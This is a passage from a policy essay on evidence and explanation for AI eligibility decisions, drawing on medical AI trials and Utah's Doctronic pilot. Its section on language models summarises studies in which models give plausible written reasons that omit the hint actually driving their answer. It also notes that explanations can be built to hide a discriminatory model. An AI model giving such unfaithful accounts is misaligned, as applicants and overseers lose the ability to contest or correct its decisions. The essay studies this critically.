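The table also leaves out 73 people who completed the procedures. The specialist centre had no complete reading for 40 of them. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still enough to pass the formal test. The other 33, or 3.9% of the 852 patients with a complete reading, had images that the system rated too poor to judge. Ten of them had the disease. If a clinic sent all 33 home, the system would in effect have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the clinic referred them all, the figure would be 88%. An agency likewise needs a rule for handling files its software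 can't read, and the vendor shouldn't be able to improve its accuracy figure by leaving them out.

Exclusions can also affect some groups more than others. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 excluded participants and 28% of those in the table. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the groups, but a simple calculation suggests that a gap this large would rarely occur by chance.

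An almost identical system had achieved 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points to the trial's better reference images, inexperienced photographers and less selected patients. An agency relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss three of every 100 people with the disease, but in the trial it missed about 13.

The trial didn't compare the system directly with doctors. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, eye specialists examining patients by hand found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies involved different patients, so the gap between the system and the specialists is uncertain.

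### Why eligibility is harder

Almost all the information IDx-DR needs is visible in the eye. Graders have an established scale for retinal damage, and the researchers could check the system's photographs against better ones. By contrast, no instrument measures how many hours of home care a person needs, and psychiatrists assessing the same disability claimant often disagree widely.

Even in diagnosing eye disease, an AI system's measured accuracy depends on the standard used to judge it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch test in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. The eligibility criteria for benefits leave far more room for interpretation than either set.

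The consequences of a mistake by IDx-DR are also easier to limit than those of a mistake in an eligibility decision. If IDx-DR wrongly flags a patient, he sees a specialist, who finds nothing and sends him home. If it wrongly clears him, he should have another examination within a year. When an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, no second examination follows unless the applicant asks for one.

Finally, applicants can change their answers to get the result they want, which patients can't do with their retinas. IDx-DR is therefore a good model for how to run a trial, but its success doesn't show that software can judge disability.

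### Effects on people

An accurate system can still leave people worse off if they give up before finishing its process. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply to each of two services. In the first, 5% give up and human assessors approve 90% of the rest, so 855 people get the benefit. In the second, 15% abandon an online interview and software approves 95% of the rest, so about 808 people get it. Comparing only completed applications would favour the software.

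A randomised trial would show this because it follows everyone assigned to each route, including those who drop out. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of IDx-DR's technology, which assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a normal referral to an eye doctor. All of the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The trial was small and didn't measure whether anyone's sight improved, but it did show that more people completed an examination, which the 2018 accuracy trial couldn't have shown.

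An agency could run a similar trial cheaply by introducing the software office by office in random order. It would compare how long applicants waited, how many gave up, how many ran out of money and how many went into hospital over the next year. To protect applicants during the trial, a qualified assessor could decide every case that the software would refuse. The trial would then measure only the effects of automatic approval, so the agency would need a further trial before it let the software refuse anyone.

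A randomised trial is worth the delay for software that refuses people without review. Vendors may object that their software will be out of date before the trial ends, which is a reason to choose outcomes that appear within months and to keep the version fixed while the trial runs. The objection is stronger for software that can only speed up approvals, because it cannot refuse anyone.

### Language models

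Large language models do very well on some written medical cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise in which the solver has to ask for each piece of information. The best AI system reached the right diagnosis in about 85% of cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. The comparison disadvantaged the physicians, who couldn't look anything up or consult colleagues.

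AI systems can perform much worse when ordinary people supply the information. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. People left out important details and sometimes overlooked the right answer when a model offered it. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures, so developers can't substitute simulated applicants for real ones.

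The 2026 *Nature Medicine* study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Anyone who claims that newer models do so in benefits interviews can test the claim with real applicants.

Written cases can expose weaknesses too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases in several variations. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice often changed when a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms. Care assessors regularly hear such remarks, for example from a husband who insists that his wife is managing fine.

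Few studies test AI directly on eligibility decisions. Gartner (2024), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, trained language models to predict from written case descriptions whether independent reviewers would overturn an insurer's refusal. This task is closer to a coverage decision than a medical quiz is, but it covers only refusals that somebody appealed. It is even harder to find published trials in which a language model decides disability or care-needs claims and an independent panel grades its decisions.

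### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a language-model system, built by the company Doctronic, that decides whether patients qualify for a prescription renewal. The system interviews the patient, checks a record of medicines dispensed by pharmacies and can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and can't start a new drug or change a dose. The state suspended some of its rules on medical practice to allow the test.

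The initial evidence was thin. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic offered its own July 2025 study, in which its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video or phone consultations and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether a blood-pressure drug is still safe after two years. Another limitation is that the study measured agreement with clinicians, who may have been wrong.

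Utah relies on staged review to make up for this. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the safeguards meaningful. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so the system is only decision support. For the next 1,000, Healthesystems says, physicians review the decisions afterwards. Doctronic has since described this second phase as a check on 10% of cases. From this phase on, the system substitutes for the physician's judgement. In the last phase, physicians check random samples.

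Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all from its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, physicians did not agree with six or seven of the AI's recommended renewals and considered about nine of its referrals overly cautious.

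Doctronic also reports a figure of 97%, based on a looser standard that counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, not the 91% that the first had accepted. If a second physician had reviewed those too and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations. An impartial method would also send a random sample of the accepted renewals for a second opinion.

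The physicians work for Doctronic, and they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they may have missed whatever the AI missed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record can leave out, including recent blood tests, new kidney disease, a pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If a man with failing kidneys collects his tablets every month, his pharmacy record may show no sign of a problem.

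The state's office replies that many ordinary renewals rest on equally little information. Clinics approve batches of requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can supply some emergency refills from their own records. That is a fair point, but the office concedes in its memorandum that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that a full medical history matters most in long-term illness. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet describe the system's safety with confidence, partly because the patients who choose to use it may be unusual.

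The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Physicians were still authorising every prescription, so this shows little about how safe the AI would be alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

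Doctronic's founders answer that delay also kills people. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes their blog as saying that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines. One of the founders attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and no study shows how much of that share the system would prevent. A randomised trial could measure whether patients offered the AI go without their medicine less often.

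Utah's Medical Licensing Board says it learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every refill. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

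The state has since tightened the rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two drugs have come off the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The pilot could originally have left the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug. Now each group of medicines needs 250. This is an improvement, but even 250 faultless renewals in a group would show only that its error rate is below about 1.2%. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it.

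Other Utah pilots have explicit pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes for acne, needs 95% agreement and must not miss any case that its rules reserve for a physician, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

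Pass marks should be set in advance, but agreement with clinicians is an awkward measure to base them on. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, claims that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If they agree about 91% of the time, another physician in the AI's place would fail Legion's 98% agreement test. A system that passed might have had easier cases, or reviewers who approved whatever it recommended. IDx-DR's readers couldn't do that because they never saw its answers. Utah could use this method by asking some physicians to decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

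Utah now plans to use outside evaluators. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports they will independently assess a product's expected benefits and likely failures, while the state will make the final decision on whether to admit it.

### When old evidence stops counting

Each of these studies tests one version of the software, with one set of questions, on the people who applied at the time. If the software, the questions or the applicants change, the results may no longer hold.

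For example, after physicians called some of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, a founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The change might spare patients an unnecessary wait, but the AI might also approve some requests it had been right to refer. The agreement rates from the first five months can't show how many.

An update can do harm even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions are each right in 95% of cases but make their mistakes on different people. One applicant in ten will get a different decision from the new version, and for half of those applicants the old decision was right and the new one is wrong. If an agency uses a language model over the internet, the supplier may also replace the model without telling the agency.

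After a small update, the agency can run the new version beside the old one, without acting on its answers, and count how often the two disagree, instead of repeating the whole series of studies. If they disagree in 2% of cases, the error rate can't have risen by more than two percentage points. In 10,000 cases, a panel would judge the 200 disagreements and check whether the losses fall mainly on one group. The agency should set a limit on disagreements in advance and require a new prospective comparison if they exceed it.

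This shortcut doesn't work when the form changes, because the two versions no longer receive the same information. If the question changes from "Can you wash yourself?" to "Can you wash yourself safely every day?", many people will truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. A system that treats the answers as equivalent will give some of them the wrong result. The agency has to collect new answers from real applicants. It also has to do this if the law changes who qualifies.

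Applicants' answers can also change even if the software and the form don't. Few people know which answers matter during a trial, but after launch an adviser may notice that "I sometimes need help" earns no points while "I usually need help" earns three. Her clients learn to say "usually", and some receive more than they should. People without an adviser keep saying "sometimes" and may lose out, especially if officials respond by raising the threshold for everyone. Applicants can rehearse answers for a human assessor too, but the assessor can check them by asking for specifics, such as what happened yesterday morning.

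Monitoring after launch should cover applicants' answers as well as the decisions. If the share of applicants who answer "usually" jumps from 30% to 50% in three months, their health probably hasn't changed that quickly. Random audits can then show whether errors have increased. It also helps to keep sending a small random share of applications to human assessors who don't see the system's result. Otherwise, the agency will eventually have no recent human decisions to compare with the system's, and developers may train the next version on the system's mistakes.

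### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have agreed on several checklists for reporting such studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models and requires researchers to report where their data came from, whom they included, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the IDx-DR trial. Its items include the reference standard, the data used to build and test the AI, what happened to each participant, and possible unfairness between groups.

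PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people judging someone else's prediction model. Its questions about the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis help them judge how likely the results are to be biased and whether they apply to their setting. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small trials of decision support with real patients. Authors have to report how clinicians used the system, how often they followed it, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study.

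These guidelines would help an agency spot a vendor that had left out its unreadable files or tested its software on the cases used to train it, but none sets a pass mark. A system that wrongly refused half of all eligible applicants could satisfy every item in STARD-AI, provided its developers reported the result in full.

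## What explanation is owed to the person, and can an AI system give it?

When an agency refuses someone home care, it can explain the refusal in four ways. It can publish its rules, give the reasons for the decision, tell the applicant what would have changed the result, or release enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the decision. People call all four "explanation", so an agency can claim to have explained a refusal without giving the applicant the kind they need.

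### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose Joan, a widow of 81, applies to an agency that uses a fixed points score and funds home care from 10 points upwards.

| Question | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points | Joan's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | Alone | With reminders | With hands-on help | 2 |
| Walking indoors | Unaided | With a frame | With another person | 2 |
| Meals | Cooks | Reheats food | Can't prepare food | 2 |
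| Memory | No problem | Sometimes forgetful | Often confused | 0 |
| Falls in the past six months | None | One | Two or more | 2 |
| Total | | | | 8 |

**Publication of the rules.** An agency might publish a rule that it funds home care for anyone who scores 10 points or more, with a table of the points for each answer. This helps the agency earn public trust, because a dementia charity can see that constant confusion earns only 4 points and campaign for more. But Joan can't learn from the table what the agency recorded about her.

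**Reasons for this decision.** "You scored 8 points and needed 10. We recorded that you wash with reminders, walk with a frame, reheat your meals, have no memory problem and have fallen once in the past six months. The number of falls comes from your doctor's letter of 4 June." Joan can now correct the facts. She has fallen twice, but she never told her doctor about the second fall, which happened at her sister's house.

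The agency could tell Joan what would have changed the result: "You would have qualified with two more points, for example if you had fallen twice or needed hands-on help to wash." This helps her decide whether to contest the refusal, because correcting the number of falls would be enough to win. If she had scored 4, the same correction would have left her at 6, still too low, and she could have avoided an appeal. Applicants can also learn from this kind of explanation which answers to exaggerate, so the agency may want evidence of the second fall.

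**An explanation with enough detail to reproduce the result** might read: "Score version 3.2, in force from 1 May. Washing 2 and walking 2 (home visit, 11 June); meals 2 (telephone interview, 9 June); memory 0 (screening test, 11 June); falls 2 (doctor's letter, 4 June). Total 8, cut-off 10, no override." Joan may have little use for this, but her adviser or an auditor can check each entry against its source, repeat the sum, and notice if, for example, the software applied last year's cut-off.

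British benefit claimants are already entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. Information about the rules inside the software is harder to get. The magazine cites a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which in September 2025 listed nine automated tools used in welfare administration. The charity classed six as "low transparency", meaning the public has minimal information about them.

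### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Joan's agency can give all four explanations because its score is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow every step from input to result. Such models can be written by hand or learned from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a program that searches past data for a short list of if-then rules. One of its lists predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using three rules about age and past crimes. Rudin, a computer scientist, reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

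Long forms also make factual errors harder to correct, because Joan can check five answers but would struggle to check 130. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

No one can follow how a neural network with thousands of internal weights reaches a decision. Its developers usually offer a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. LIME and SHAP are popular methods.

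LIME makes many altered copies of one application, perhaps with one fewer fall or a slightly higher age, and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, often the average applicant, and divides the difference in their scores among the inputs. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

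The two methods can give Joan opposite reasons for the same refusal. Suppose the agency replaces its points score with a learned model that happens to work like this, although in practice nobody could write its formula down:

need score = 2 × walking difficulty − weekly hours of family help (counting at most 6)

Joan's walking difficulty is 4 and her daughter helps for 10 hours a week, so her score is 2 × 4 − 6 = 2, below the cut-off of 6. A typical applicant has a walking difficulty of 5 and no family help, and scores 10. SHAP divides the 8-point difference into 2 points for walking and 6 for the daughter's help, which makes that help look like the main reason for the refusal. But if LIME varies the help only between 8 and 12 hours, the score doesn't change, so LIME gives the help no weight and treats Joan's walking as the only factor that matters.

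Both calculations are correct. SHAP shows why Joan scores lower than a typical applicant, while LIME shows which small changes to her own application would alter her score. But Joan would respond differently to a letter based on each. With LIME, she would go to a physiotherapist for evidence about her walking, and with SHAP, she would explain that her daughter is about to move away. The results also depend on each method's settings. LIME would find that the daughter's help affects the score if it varied that help from 0 to 12 hours, and SHAP would find no effect if it compared Joan with people whose families also help for 10 hours.

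*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular explanation methods often conflict in practice, and that data scientists have no principled way to choose between them. Some use the method they like best. A vendor could choose the one that makes its model look best. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP, two such methods, both produce harmless-looking explanations.

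Rudin objects to post hoc explanations in principle. If a simple stand-in matched the network on every case, the agency could use the stand-in instead of the network. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows whether Joan's case is among them. A stand-in can also reach the same results from different information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, and that the journalists had described their own model rather than COMPAS.

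An agency can avoid a stand-in by changing one input and running the real model again. If Joan's daughter helped for only two hours a week, Joan's score would be 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 and she would qualify. That result is true of the real model, however complicated the model is. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) similarly suggests letting people request the output for different inputs. Somebody still has to choose which changes to report, and some, such as Joan being five years older, are useless to the applicant because she can't make them.

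### Can a language model report its own reasons?

A language model can write Joan a clear, courteous letter that gives reasons. Researchers call those reasons faithful if they reflect what determined the answer. They test for this by deliberately introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether it appears in the model's stated reasons.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, they gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

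Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of these models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the detail in a letter is not evidence that it gives the real reasons for a decision.

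In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that repeatedly answers yes to both, with a reasonable-sounding argument each time, is probably not getting its answers from the arguments. This happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since the same Claude model usually failed to acknowledge hints in the earlier tests, a good result on one faithfulness test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

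*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, gives grounds for optimism. When a hint was too complicated for the model to use without written working, that working nearly always appeared in its text. Adding up an applicant's income from 12 bank statements may also require written working. Reacting to a doctor's remark that she was "well groomed" does not, so the remark's influence can more easily stay hidden.

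Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they may be more faithful or less. An agency can test the model it intends to use by taking a random sample of refusal letters, changing the fact in each case file that the letter gives as the reason, and running the case again several times, since a language model's answers vary. If the letter cites Joan's ability to cook, and the model still refuses her when the file says she can't, that ability didn't decide the case by itself. It might still have been one of two reasons, each sufficient for refusal, so the agency should also change the reasons together.

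An unfaithful letter can do harm because it is persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, which included explanations written by language models. With these explanations, lay participants became more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians better resisted incorrect advice. Most applicants are lay people, and one with a good case may give up because the refusal letter sounds well reasoned.

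### Do explanations help staff notice a bad system?

Agencies might also hope that explanations will help their staff catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with hospital clinicians in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their X-rays and test results, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

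The clinicians worked alone on two patients, had advice from an imaginary colleague on one, and had an AI model's predictions for six. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that the researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers also gave explanations to 226 clinicians, chosen at random, and none to 231. The explanations were heatmaps, coloured patches on the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the prediction.

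Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The AI changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model had lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the explanations recovered only about two of them. The researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. In an image published with the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for a supposed case of pneumonia highlights the bones, which show age, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

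The experiment was limited because it was an online survey and its participants were younger than average for their profession. Heatmaps are also a poor kind of explanation because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of an image classifier whose heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". More clinicians might have noticed a sentence such as "we predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80".

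No direct replication seems to have appeared, but related studies suggest that written explanations can be worse. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large simulation of clinical decision support, text explanations led clinicians to rely far too much on the AI, although they could help when combined with heatmaps. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) also found that participants tended to follow wrong advice more often when it came with a post hoc explanation, but that evidence is weak because each group saw only one wrong prediction.

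Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI support alone and 82.7% with explanations added, though 20 of them did worse with explanations. In a study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be due to chance. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* identified 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

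The results are poor partly because people look for shortcuts. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research showing that users often don't engage with explanations analytically, and that designs which force them to think first are less pleasant to use. An assessor with 30 files to finish by Friday may feel reassured just because the system gives reasons.

Unlike the clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment, who weren't reading about their own lives, Joan knows how often she has fallen and has a strong motive to read the letter closely. The experiment is good evidence against relying on staff to use explanations as a safety check, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless to applicants.

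### Accuracy or explanation?

If explanations so often fail to help, perhaps agencies should demand proof of accuracy instead. The philosopher Alex John London made that case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They trust these drugs because patients who take them do better. Surgeons did have a convincing theory for removing as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, but trials eventually proved it wrong. London concludes that where doctors understand causes poorly, a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones will lead to avoidable deaths.

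Babic and colleagues largely agree about diagnosis and treatment. They write that post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a model works, and that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. They think regulators should ask for well-designed trials instead. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also doubt that current methods can justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend rigorous validation.

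Rudin shares their distrust of post hoc explanations but concludes instead that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She thinks this often involves no loss of accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, they found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Being able to understand the results helped them find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions much more.

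Her argument fits a care-needs form with 20 questions very well, but a 1,000-page medical file less well, because somebody first has to turn the pages into organised facts that a simple model can use. A language model could do that, with a page reference for each fact, and a published score could then produce the result. Joan could check the facts and the sum, but she would have to spot for herself anything the language model had missed.

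London's argument is weaker for eligibility than for treatment. A psychiatrist can see whether lithium is helping and stop it if it isn't, and the patient can decline to take it. When an agency refuses Joan care, often no later event would reveal a mistake. She can only contest the decision, and to do that she needs to know what to dispute. The law also entitles her to care if she meets certain criteria. Even if a model predicted her need perfectly from her postcode and shopping habits, the prediction wouldn't identify which criterion she failed.

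Explanations can also reduce the number of errors that survive. If a system wrongly refuses a share e of eligible applicants, and a share c of those mistakes is later corrected, the share left without help is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply. An opaque system wrongly refuses 4% of them, and because the people refused can't tell what went wrong, only 10% of the mistakes are corrected. That leaves 360 people without care. A points score wrongly refuses 5%, but its letters help people correct 40% of the mistakes, so it leaves only 300 without care despite being less accurate.

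But the result depends on the numbers. If the opaque system wrongly refused only 3%, it would leave 270 people without care and would be the better choice. A 40% correction rate may also be optimistic. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refusals by American Medicare Advantage plans, so clearer letters would have to persuade many more people to respond. An agency could measure this by sending two versions of its refusal letter at random and counting how many errors each version helps uncover.

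So a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh an explanation, but a vendor should have to prove that its system is that much more accurate than a good interpretable model built from the same data. London's demand for proof applies to interpretable models too, because a score that Joan can recompute may still be badly designed.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for eligibility decisions. If an AI system predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people competing for a scarce resource should know in advance how the choice will be made. The same reasoning would apply to home care, where budgets are also limited.

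### The charge of a double standard

Human assessors don't always know their own reasons either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they praised its quality, and nobody mentioned position. Their answers closely resemble those of the language models that didn't mention a hint.

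*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold software to an unrealistic standard. A judge who gives reasons for a sentence doesn't reveal what happened in his brain, and his reasons may hide motives he isn't aware of. We accept them because they are useful. The paper argues that software should give the same sort of account, such as which factors counted and how heavily, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or software decides.

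People may demand more explanation from AI partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this belief makes people worry less about opaque human decisions, according to the psychology writer Young (2022).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. An agency can't redesign an assessor's brain, but it can often choose a points score over a neural network. If a more transparent system is available with few drawbacks, the opacity of people is no reason to reject it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms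 in some situations.

The first premise is doubtful too, because it treats transparency as one thing. Human assessors and software are good at different kinds of explanation:

| | Published points score | Opaque predictor | Language model | Human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | In full | Legal criteria, but not how the model applies them | Legal criteria and written instructions | Legal criteria and guidance |
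| Reasons for this decision | Exact | Approximate | Fluent, possibly not the real ones | Fluent, possibly not the real ones |
| What would have changed the result | Exact | Found by running it again | Found by running it many times | The assessor's guess |
| Reproduction | By hand | If the agency keeps the same version and inputs | If it also fixes the settings and the output is stable | Unreliable, since another assessor may disagree |

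Another advantage of a human assessor is that a tribunal can question her and hold her to her answer. Suppose she refused Joan because Joan "manages her own meals". The tribunal can ask what she saw in the kitchen, and whether she would have approved Joan if the fridge had been empty. If she says yes, and a neighbour in fact brings every meal, the tribunal overturns the refusal. It doesn't matter much whether she was really thinking about meals when she decided, because she has committed herself to that reason and others can check it against the facts, the law and her decisions about other people.

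Zerilli and colleagues could reply that questioning may only teach an assessor to rationalise more skilfully. That is true of how she explains her motives, but rationalising can't change facts about the applicant, such as whether there is food in the fridge. A stronger objection is that most applicants never reach a tribunal, so most assessors are never questioned.

People can also question software, in some ways more thoroughly than they can question an assessor. They can have it decide Joan's case 500 times, with one fact changed each time and no memory of the earlier answers, which no assessor could do. But nothing ensures that software will apply the reason it gives in one case to the next. A language model can refuse Joan, giving as its reason that she reheats her own meals, and then approve the next applicant who does exactly the same.

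The agency has to make that commitment. It would adopt the reasons in every letter as its own, and if Joan disproved the stated reason, it would have to approve her or have a person decide her case from scratch. It could not go back to the model for another reason to refuse her. If an agency won't accept those terms, it evidently doesn't trust the reasons in its software's letters, and Joan has no grounds to trust them either.

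## Does a human reviewer make weaker evidence acceptable?

A good reviewer can make a less accurate AI system acceptable, but the agency then has to prove that its reviewers catch mistakes, in addition to testing the system itself. Vendors and agencies often argue that a system needs less proof if a person signs every decision, on the grounds that the person will catch its mistakes.

Let e be the share of the system's results that are wrong, d the share of those wrong results that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right results that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

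e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who corrects 60% of its mistakes and overturns 1% of its right results brings the error rate down to 4.9%. A reviewer who corrects only 10% of the mistakes and overturns 2% of the right results raises it to 10.8%.

A reviewer reduces errors with this system only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one, because right results are nine times as common. More accurate systems are easier for a reviewer to make worse, because this ratio has to be higher. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

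### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads reviewers to make errors of omission, such as never asking a frail applicant about falls because the software raised no concern, and errors of commission, such as signing a refusal that a nurse's letter in the file contradicts. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, although they were free to ignore it.

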